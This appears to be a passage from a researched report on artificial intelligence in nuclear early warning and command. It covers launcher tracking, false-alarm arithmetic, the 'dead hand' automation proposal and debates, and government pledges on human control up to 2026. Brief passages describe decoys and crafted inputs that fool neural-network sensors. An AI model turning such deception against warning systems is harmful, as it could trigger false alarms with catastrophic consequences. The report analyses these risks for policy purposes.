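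Even after an attacker finds a launcher, the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to estimate how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the area that one launcher could have reached. With a flight time of ten minutes, it would take three of the largest American submarine warheads, at 475 kilotons each, or five of the 100-kiloton type. Against 200 launchers, that comes to 600 or 1,000 warheads, even if AI had located every launcher. An attacker firing cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would have to assemble forces near the launchers, which the defender would probably notice. Geist and Lohn conclude that states could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance, and could check each other's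 compliance without inspecting software.

A state hiding its launchers can use AI too. At RAND's second workshop, a group made up largely of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. Another group disagreed. It included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that a second cannot distinguish from the real thing. This group thought that most machine learning was inherently open to such deception, so a state could always find ways to mislead the search. A decoy that fools a piece of software once may fool it everywhere, and an attacker should fear such correlated failures. Participants in the third workshop preferred the cruder approach of attacking the sensors and communication links.

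A more recent essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point develops this objection. It notes that both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, radar echo and heat of real equipment, and suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine in the same way. It predicts that the advantage will pass back and forth between hiders and finders, with neither side sure who is ahead. That uncertainty might discourage a first strike, but it might also encourage both sides to build more weapons.

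Submarines are the hardest case for the argument. According to Horowitz and colleagues, an attacker must detect a contact, establish that it is a missile submarine, track it, and bring a weapon within range before losing it. It must do this to every submarine at sea at nearly the same time, since an attack on one would alert the rest. Swarms of cheap underwater drones would struggle at each step. Small vehicles carry weak sensors and run out of power, and messages travel only short distances under water at low data rates. Relays on the surface would extend the range, but the defender could jam them. The attacker could concentrate its search on narrow passages, but only Chinese and British submarines have to go through them to reach their main targets, and the defender can place its own forces there.

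Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, made the related complaint that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for their claim as it applied to American missile submarines. Lieber and Press do cite a historical precedent, that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. This shows that submarines are not inherently safe, but since the Americans managed without AI, it does not show that AI would have made much difference.

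Some of these objections will last longer than others. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had yet shown reliable control of so many vehicles at once. Control is a software problem, and software has improved a great deal since then. The limits on batteries and underwater communication depend much less on software.

The argument therefore holds best for a small, land-based force within easy reach of a rival with many sensors, and worst for submarines in the open ocean. Geist and Lohn report that the United States wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's launchers, and that Russia and China fear the same technology would mature into a threat to them. They also stress that a state may react to such a capability before it works, or even if it never does.

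### Would AI cause false alarms or prevent them?

The optimistic case begins with how much intelligence goes unread. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at an Arctic base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, months after American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. With software that matched the photographs at once, the commanders would have known that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

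The case is persuasive, but the Suez false alarm of 1956 came from mistakenly connecting separate reports. A program that is good at connecting evidence will find more real patterns, but it may also find more imaginary ones. Whether it helps depends on how often it is wrong, which matters particularly when the events it looks for are rare.

In an invented example, the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. The warning system almost never misses an attack, and its chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000 per day. Over a million days, one would expect one real attack and ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would therefore be genuine, even though the system is right on 99.999 per cent of days.

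These figures assume a very low rate of false alarms. A daily rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm in about 274 years, whereas the American system had at least four in the seven months to June 1980. At one false alarm a year, only about 1 alarm in 2,700 would be genuine. The problem also applies to simple software and human watch officers, so it is not an argument against AI in particular. But it does show how much better than the old systems an AI would have to be before anyone should act on its alarm alone.

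The same arithmetic shows the value of requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. If two systems each give a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in 10 billion days on average. An alarm from both would then be genuine more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The benefit comes almost entirely from the independence of the errors, which is a good reason to be careful about an AI that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment. The merged picture may be more accurate on an ordinary day, but one software fault could corrupt both sources of evidence.

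How far an alarm should be believed also depends on the political situation. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 1,000. At the original false-alarm rate, they would then be right to be 99 per cent certain that an alarm was real. If they have overestimated the danger, however, the same reasoning will lead them to believe a false alarm. Petrov likewise considered how plausible an attack was when he doubted that one would involve only five missiles. If a warning system reports only a confidence level, political leaders cannot see the assumed chance of an attack behind it, which is the part of the calculation they are best placed to question.

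To show by testing that a system is good enough, its designers might want to be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in a million per day. If they just ran it and waited, they would need about 3 million days without a false alarm, or some 8,200 years. They could shorten this by replaying old recordings or simulating millions of days, but a simulation, like the specifications that Borning criticised, leaves out whatever nobody thought of.

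Training data are better for some tasks than for others. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rocket plumes, which a network can use to learn to distinguish a plume from sunlight on clouds. Lowther and McGiffin similarly note in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) that existing sensors already collect abundant training data. The only data on attacks come from simulations, a limitation Horowitz stressed to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019). Predicting an attack before launch is harder still. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to respond to a strike it fears.

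Operators can also cause errors by trusting a machine too much or too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases a human had the final decision, but the crew trusted a mistaken signal from the automated radar. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would never trust an automatic fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted one anyway, and some later remembered confirming evidence that had not existed. Horowitz and colleagues also cite the opposite tendency, in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Operators of a warning system with a record of false alarms might therefore dismiss a real one.

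Some of this bias comes from the design of the display. The Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although its sensors had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display should show what the sensors measured and leave the interpretation to the officer. This takes a little extra time and would be possible with or without AI.

Governments also disagree about which error is worse. Making a detector more sensitive means that it misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms. American officials have worried mainly about false alarms. Chinese officials, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, worry more that a fast, stealthy strike would destroy their forces before any alarm sounded. The same AI could therefore reduce false alarms in one country and increase them in another, because the two would set it differently. A state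 with a secure second strike can miss the first few minutes of an attack and still retaliate, so its need for early warning depends partly on how well its forces can stay hidden.

The one historical example of strategic warning by computer is discouraging. During the Cold War the KGB developed a program named VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Soviet intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted what their leaders already believed about American intentions, and the program turned these reports into figures that reinforced the belief. This account comes from a 1990 American intelligence review. VRYAN did not use machine learning, but a modern system trained on the same reports would have learned the same bias.

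Crafted inputs that can fool a neural network are a danger here too. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who believes it has found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless. An attacker confident enough to try this would be dangerous even if the trick failed.

Geist and Lohn's workshop participants expected the greatest danger just after a new capability arrived, while its users were still learning where it failed. They thought AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people and so improve stability. That is plausible for recognising a plume or a decoy, because people can build up experience with those tasks. But nobody has experience in judging that a nuclear attack is under way, so it is difficult to see how the learning period would end.

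### Does shrinking decision time call for automation?

In August 2019 two specialists with long experience of the American nuclear forces proposed the most drastic use of AI in the literature. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated response to nuclear attack because of what they called "attack-time compression". Missiles had already cut the warning time from the hours a bomber took to half an hour or less. Stealthy cruise missiles, they wrote, might now arrive undetected, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might strike six minutes after launch. The president might no longer have time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces to carry it out.

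They considered three ways out that did not depend on AI:

- **Absorb the blow.** The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept many deaths before it responded, and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
- **Strike first.** It could improve its intelligence and attack when an enemy seemed about to do so. Lowther and McGiffin called this contrary to American values but possibly better than destruction.
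- **Threaten the enemy with the same problem.** It could place fast or stealthy weapons near Russia and China, in the hope that shared danger would bring them to negotiate.

The fourth option was an AI system. The president would choose in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and order the forces to carry it out. In Lowther and McGiffin's terms, the order would change from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct". They distinguished this from the Soviet Perimeter because the American system would assess the incoming attack itself. As Field points out, it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. That removes a valuable check, since an explosion on one's own territory is far harder to misinterpret than a radar signal.

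The critics first disputed Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the president's time to respond to an attack was shrinking. O'Brien went through the new Russian weapons one by one. Avangard, a glider that separates from a ballistic missile and manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is slower over long distances than an ordinary missile warhead, so it gives the president more time. Its target is harder to predict, but a president can see roughly how many gliders are coming. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, can reach harbours but not the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles off the American coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia designed the new weapons to get past American missile defences, which is also how Putin has described them.

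The six-minute figure looks less novel when converted to distance. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers around 550 kilometres in that time. An attacker would have to launch it from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close to the target, and a state that can do this could already attack at short notice with older missiles. Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger argument about stealthy cruise missiles, because an undetected missile gives no warning time at all. But an AI cannot respond to an attack that its sensors have not picked up, so the money would be better spent on sensors that can detect these missiles.

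Faster software also wouldn't help at every stage. On Blair's timeline, ground radars must wait at least ten minutes for the missiles to rise above their horizon, and no algorithm can shorten that wait. AI could speed up the assessment of satellite data and the president's briefing, perhaps saving a few minutes. To save much more, it would have to replace the president's deliberation or act before the radar data arrived. Lowther and McGiffin partly concede this, writing that AI may reduce the pressure only "to a small degree" if it detects attacks and chooses among planned options, and that a president with six minutes would still have a fundamental problem.

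Horowitz gave a more basic reply when he told Field that a country able to retaliate after absorbing an attack does not need to respond within minutes. The American missiles at risk are those in silos, and the submarines at sea would survive whether the president decided in six minutes or six hours. Lowther and McGiffin object that by the time of a second strike, a first strike has already killed Americans. This is true, but retaliating on warning would not save those people either, because it cannot stop missiles already in flight, though it can destroy weapons the enemy has kept in reserve.

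A better version of the argument concerns the command system rather than the weapons. Submarines are no use for retaliation if everyone entitled to give them orders is dead or cut off. Lowther (2019) emphasised this problem in his answer to the critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He feared that the peacetime network and its hardened wartime back-up might both fail before a president had finished deciding. O'Brien's remedies, which are simpler than AI, include more mobile command posts, spare communication links, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed instructions for submarine captains to open if their country has been destroyed. Automation would make the response early, but each of these remedies lets somebody respond late, which is enough if the fear is of losing the chance to retaliate.

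O'Brien also doubted that an AI could cope with false or missing evidence. Lowther and McGiffin had cited AI's success at Go, but a Go program always knows where every stone is. In a war, an enemy would feed false information to the sensors, and conventional fighting might destroy many of them. If a satellite stopped transmitting, the system would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. Peter W. Singer, an expert on military technology, told Motherboard that the article contained some good ideas, such as more spending on reconnaissance, but that others were closer to bad science fiction.

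Lowther complained that the critics had attacked a straw man, since he and McGiffin had offered AI as one option among four and had chosen their title to provoke. He also argued, fairly, that critics expect an AI to be perfect although people make mistakes through stress and groupthink, and that nuclear safety has always depended on several layers of protection rather than on perfect individuals. He expected the limitations of AI in 2019 to disappear within years. He has turned out to be right about AI's general abilities, but better algorithms do not supply examples of nuclear attacks to learn from or restore a satellite that an enemy has destroyed.

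In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more detailed design. Soon after taking office, a president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the processing of warning data and show the president the response chosen earlier for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a human would intervene if they did not. In a crisis, the president would switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

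Much of the manual mode is reasonable. Presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so they would face these choices for the first time in an actual attack. A president who had thought them through in peacetime would probably decide better, and preparing this way would take only advisers and an afternoon. Horowitz and colleagues make a related argument that modest automation can give leaders more time to decide by shortening the steps that follow, such as sending orders and setting targets.

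The automatic mode has the weaknesses of both earlier arguments. Agreement between algorithms is reassuring only if their errors are independent, and algorithms that learn from the same simulations and read the same sensors will tend to fail together. If they disagree and a human has to intervene, the time the system was meant to save is lost. The closest scenario in the library may not match the real situation well. The president would turn the system on in a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous and an enemy has the strongest reason to interfere with the sensors.

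The announcement to the enemy is supposed to make up for this by deterring an attack. The idea resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one wins by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software is hard to display in this way. A state could not easily prove that the machine was on, and the enemy might suspect that a human could still turn it off. The state would then have given up flexibility without gaining deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz later used surveys to test whether people find automated threats more believable.

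The debate was about the United States, which on Horowitz and colleagues' reasoning is among the states least likely to automate, because its second strike is so secure. They predict that weaker states are more likely to do so, and at least one sign supports this. In 2022, according to the Modern War Institute, North Korea declared that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The statement may refer to standing orders for officers rather than software. But it reflects the same fear that Lowther and McGiffin described, and North Korea has far fewer weapons than the United States, a much smaller territory and no large submarine fleet to retaliate later.

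## How did it reach heads of state, legislatures and the United Nations?

No government has publicly adopted anything like Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. From 2021 onwards, official documents mostly took the opposite position, with governments promising in increasingly formal settings to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These promises are short and similarly worded, but some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the warning that prompts it.

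### An American clause goes abroad

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up, published a final report in March 2021 that mostly argued for more military AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the commission's forecast that AI would first automate some of the steps between a sensor and a weapon. Something "akin to a web" would later replace this chain, passing information from many sensors to people and machines at once. The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons, recommending that the United States publicly affirm that only humans could authorise their use and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

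The principle therefore entered American policy as a limit on a programme that the commission otherwise wanted to speed up, which may explain why it was so narrow. The commission wanted a person to authorise a launch but was content for machines to do much of the work before that.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the NPT. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, and described this as long-standing policy. Satellite warnings and lists of options both inform the president's decision, so the word "informing" means the promise applies from the first minutes of Blair's timeline. Later that year the Biden administration made nearly the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear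 policy. It said it would keep a human "in the loop", a phrase from the autonomous weapons debate.

In February 2023 the State Department tried to turn the 2022 clause into an international commitment by launching a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of voluntary guidelines that any government could endorse. The original draft repeated the clause almost word for word, but the published version does not contain it. One likely reason is that most of the governments the United States hoped to attract had no nuclear weapons, and so had nothing to promise. More than 50 governments went on to endorse the declaration without the clause.

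A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in Spain in 2026. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, thinks they have done important work but can do little about nuclear weapons. Their agenda runs from AI safety to autonomous weapons, and they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. A broad agenda gives every country a reason to attend, but a forum without the support of the three largest nuclear powers is unlikely to influence how they run their warning systems.

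### Biden, Xi and Congress

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their governments reported afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had agreed on the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently.

This was the first time the leaders of two rival nuclear powers had addressed the subject together, and it brought in China, which had not joined the 2022 paper. The wording was narrower than what the United States had already promised with its allies, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and left out everything that informs it. If a machine assessed an attack and ranked the responses, and Xi or Biden then chose one, both governments could say that they had kept their word. The statement appeared in each side's published account of the meeting,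 not in a treaty, and it included no definitions or arrangements for verifying compliance.

In April 2023, US Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House of Representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and in 2024 settled for a statement of policy in the annual defence act. According to Kimball, the statement made it US policy that the use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decisions.

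That clause covers yet another part of the process. "Execution" is the work officers and launch crews do after the president has decided, and Congress insisted on human action at that stage. The words Kimball quotes do not limit the software that might have persuaded the president to give the order.

### Resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons then took up the issue. In July 2025 Mexico began consultations at the United Nations on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) lists the leading sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects. The nuclear-armed states read the resolution knowing that its sponsors want to abolish nuclear arsenals.

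The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, lent his support in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). Mexico's delegate assured the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft would cost nothing and would create no new mechanism or process (transcript in United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

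The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but on 3 November delegates were already explaining the votes they had cast, and Mexico had expected the vote on 31 October. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The other 22 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The operative part of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four paragraphs:

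1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated.
2. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should state that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The states should also report on how they apply them, voluntarily and as far as national security allows.
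3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament bodies.
4. It places the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

"Demands" is a strong word for the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. The resolution is also broader than any earlier document, covering whole systems rather than the single decision Biden and Xi addressed. Read literally, its first paragraph would require human control over a filter that removes noise from a radar signal. The sponsors can hardly have meant that, but they did not say where the requirement stops.

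The second paragraph is more precise but in one respect narrower, because it addresses the "nuclear-weapon states". The four countries that hold nuclear weapons outside the NPT could argue that the request for published policies does not apply to them. The paragraph's hardest requirement comes from the word "operationalizing". Several governments had already affirmed the principle, but none had publicly explained how its warning software, planning tools and procedures put it into effect.

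In the preamble, the sponsors said they feared that AI might distort the information on which leaders act and leave them less time to respond. They listed technical weaknesses such as malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false statements that a language model presents as fact). They also quoted the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British promise of 2022, in effect basing their demand on the nuclear states' own words, but none of those states voted for it.

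Nine countries voted against: six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* had listed all of them except the Central African Republic as opponents in committee. Mennesson and Harjani, researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, collected the reasons the nuclear-armed states gave.

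| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, France, United Kingdom | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Discussion in the Assembly was premature before the nuclear-weapon states had talked among themselves |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in RSIS's account |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
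| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None in RSIS's account |

The Western complaint is accurate, since the preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in verifying and supporting disarmament. It does not mention that better software might prevent a false alarm. But this omission is a weak reason to vote against the text, because other governments noticed it too and reacted less strongly. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but Switzerland voted in favour. Japan, which relies on US nuclear protection, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained.

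Klare offers another explanation for the American vote, which is President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024, and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Klare's explanation may well account for the American vote, but it can't account for the French and British votes. The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and neither France nor the United Kingdom was among the ten that opposed it or abstained. They seem to have objected to the narrower resolution itself, and perhaps to the idea that states without nuclear weapons should set terms for those that have them. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

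If the Assembly must wait until the nuclear-weapon states have discussed the matter, as Russia argues, those states can delay the Assembly indefinitely by not discussing it. Kimball complained in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had still not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

Pakistan made the most substantial objection. A state whose small nuclear force is within reach of a larger neighbour has reason to fear AI that finds its launchers or guides conventional missiles to them. The resolution deals only with nuclear command systems, so it covers neither danger. Pakistan's second point is also reasonable, since a state that relies on secrecy to protect a small arsenal would give up more by publishing its procedures than the United States would.

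India's abstention is harder to interpret, because India may already follow the rule it abstained on. Its October 2025 submission to the committee described human judgement and oversight as essential in military AI generally. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders closely guard their control of the weapons.

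Some supporters were also dissatisfied. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which had "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland thought that the paragraph on technical weaknesses confused the risks of AI with those of computers in general. Malfunction and intrusion were already dangers in 1979. Switzerland also thought the wording might exaggerate the threat by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, and said the text did not address what is special about human control in the nuclear field.

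The fourth paragraph ensured that the Assembly would return to the subject in autumn 2026, but it did not require anyone to propose a second resolution, and it is unclear whether one followed. The broader resolution on military AI led to informal exchanges between governments in 2026, which Kimball calls inconclusive.

### The NPT conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT held their five-yearly review in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. All five nuclear-weapon states attended, and any final document needed their consent, so an agreement on human control would have carried more weight there than in the General Assembly.

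The two largest nuclear powers seemed close to agreement in their national reports. The United States committed to always keeping a human in the loop for "informing and executing" any presidential decision to "initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. Russia reported that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders. It called this approach "an immutable constant" despite technological change.

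The American wording differs slightly from the 2022 promise, which covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The new version only requires a human in the loop for informing it. A single officer who reads out a machine's assessment might satisfy that, whereas the old wording required a human at every critical step. The change may just be an editor's shortening, since neither version was drafted as law. The word "terminate", which has received less attention, means that software may not call off a nuclear attack on its own either. This protects the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because an enemy who could trigger an automatic cancellation would have disarmed the United States.

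The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft of a final document, by conference president Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, with the fourth revision. The first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the risks of new technology, including interference with command systems and "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". The fourth revision contained neither passage, but had fuller language on dialogue and on discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

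Rauf (2026), a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency who followed the negotiations, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and had insisted on hedging it until it meant nothing. This is a single account of talks held largely in private. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe all five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments, but they are writing about disarmament commitments in general, so the two accounts are compatible. Rauf's account seems plausible because the United States, France and the United Kingdom had little reason to fight a principle that they had put forward themselves four years earlier. But they did not insist on it. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, which did not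 contain the clause.

Russia had a reason to object to agreed language in an NPT document, even on a principle it had just called immutable. A state that describes its own practice in a national report chooses the words, decides what they mean and can change them later. Agreed language would have given 190 other parties a standard to hold Russia to, and perhaps a reason to ask about Perimeter. The same consideration helps to explain the Western votes on resolution 80/23.

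The conference adopted nothing. Viet did not put the final draft forward, and he cited the dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons as "a very important reason". The final draft did not mention human control, so if the United States and Iran had settled their differences, the parties would have adopted a document without the language on AI.

The 75 parties to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons again urged the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control at the treaty's first review conference on 4 December 2026. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could make nuclear weapons more dangerous. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to an Associated Press report published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

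### Why everyone chose the same formula

Human control of nuclear weapons is one of the few principles in nuclear diplomacy that both the Pentagon and the campaigners against it have supported, partly because it requires almost nothing of the nuclear-armed states. No leader was known to be planning to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so states could promise not to do so without changing their plans or dismantling a weapon. They also did not have to disclose anything, because nobody proposed to check whether they kept the promise, and Lin thought such checks would be close to hopeless.

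Leaders also have a personal interest in the principle of keeping a human in the loop, because it preserves their own authority. Few heads of government would want to tell voters, or a ruling party, that they had given that authority to a program. States without nuclear weapons could use the principle to make a demand that their opponents would find embarrassing to reject. Diplomats already had the wording and understood the basic idea, because they had spent years discussing human control of autonomous weapons.

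These advantages all depend on the formula's vagueness. Once a government specifies which systems it covers and how others could check compliance, the formula becomes demanding and controversial. ORF describes the result as a broad consensus around "a loosely defined set of limits". The official versions differ even in which part of the process they apply to.

| Source | What must stay human | Where it applies |
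|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision | Warning, advice, decision and launch, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US law, 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution" of it | Sending and carrying out the order |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "Control and oversight" of command systems | Everywhere |
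| Russian report, 2026 | "A decisive role" for human judgement | Unspecified |
| US report, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" a decision | Warning, advice, decision and launch |

The differences in wording matter for Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which a machine would detect an attack and order the response that a president had chosen in peacetime. The president could claim that this met the Biden–Xi standard, because a human had made the decision, even if months earlier. The American law would not clearly rule it out either, since human crews would still carry out the order. It would fail under the 2022 wording, because a machine alone would have assessed the attack. It would probably also fail under resolution 80/23, though a lawyer could argue that the president had "initiated" the decision in peacetime.

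Perimeter, as Borrie describes it, would do better under these formulas. Most would permit it because it had a person at both the start and the end of the procedure, although the officers who took the last step were following a checklist and could consult nobody. If that counts as human control, the term covers only a person's place in the procedure, not whether that person could reasonably refuse.

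Meaningful control would need at least some time to think, some evidence that did not come through the machine, and real freedom to reject its advice. None of the official texts sets a minimum for any of these, so a president with seven minutes and a Pakistani commander with 45 seconds both count as being in the loop. The word "critical" in the 2022 paper leaves another gap, because software that discards unimportant satellite data does not look critical until it discards something important. RSIS lists other questions the resolution leaves open, including what counts as oversight and how anyone can hold a state to account for systems it will not describe.

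### Too weak, or a start?

Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient", an argument he made in July 2026 to the assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo. A human who approves a launch can still act on corrupted data or, under stress, defer to a computer. AI can shape war plans long before a crisis, and those plans determine which options the leader sees. Keeping a human in the loop also would not prevent a cyberattack on a conventional command network from looking like an attack on the nuclear forces that share it.

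He proposes several measures that go further:

- Keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and build in "firebreaks" that stop any sequence leading to nuclear use until a human approves it.
- Keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in prepared plans and during a war.
- Move away from plans for prompt retaliation.
- Have nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI they use in nuclear command and on how they limit the risks.

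The first of these is the most concrete, and an engineer could at least design it. It would prevent a program from launching missiles by itself, but the program's output could still mislead a president who reads it. The ban on AI in targeting would be hard to define, since planning software already calculates trajectories and it is unclear when a calculation becomes a choice. Moving away from prompt retaliation would probably do the most good. It would give the human in the loop hours instead of minutes to catch an error, whether it came from a neural network, a 46-cent chip or a tired officer. It is also the measure that nuclear-armed states are least likely to accept, because it would change how their forces operate.

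Kimball's proposals reflect a wider change in what specialists are asking for. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for security agreements that turn the "broad political principle into operational safeguards". Kimball goes further and proposes legislation and binding international rules, because a new government can drop a national policy at any time.

RSIS researchers defend the modest approach because they think it would have been unrealistic for the Assembly to impose direct limits on the nuclear-weapon states. By adopting a general norm, the Assembly gave other governments a standard to cite in a field where the nuclear-armed states had disclosed almost nothing. It also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, and definitions and confidence-building measures could then develop gradually. On this view, the votes against the resolution suggest that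 its opponents expected it to have some effect, since governments rarely bother to oppose a text that they expect to have none.

That last inference is shaky, because the nuclear-armed states often vote against disarmament resolutions that have changed nothing. Better evidence for the norm comes from Washington. The second Trump administration dropped much of its predecessor's diplomacy on military AI and pushed the armed forces to adopt the technology faster, but its report to the NPT conference repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop. The promise survived a hostile change of government, so it has some force, if only because abandoning it would require an explanation.

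A norm can also matter most before anyone is tempted to break it. If AI becomes much better than people at reading sensor data, officers who want to automate a further step will have to argue against their government's public promise, and their opponents inside the government will be able to quote it. But such a promise works best in states that already have secure forces and some public debate. Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to automate to be strongest in states that lack secure forces, and North Korea, the clearest example, voted against the resolution.

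## Who carried the subject to a wider public, and why?

While governments were taking up the subject, a fairly small group of institutes, campaigners and foundations brought it to people who do not read arms control journals. Most of them had worked on nuclear weapons for decades. Organisations concerned mainly with AI, and some of the companies that build it, joined later.

### The Doomsday Clock and the films

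Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of a man-made catastrophe as the time left before midnight. A board of scientists and policy experts now sets the Clock every January and publishes its reasons. The Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 500,000 website readers a month.

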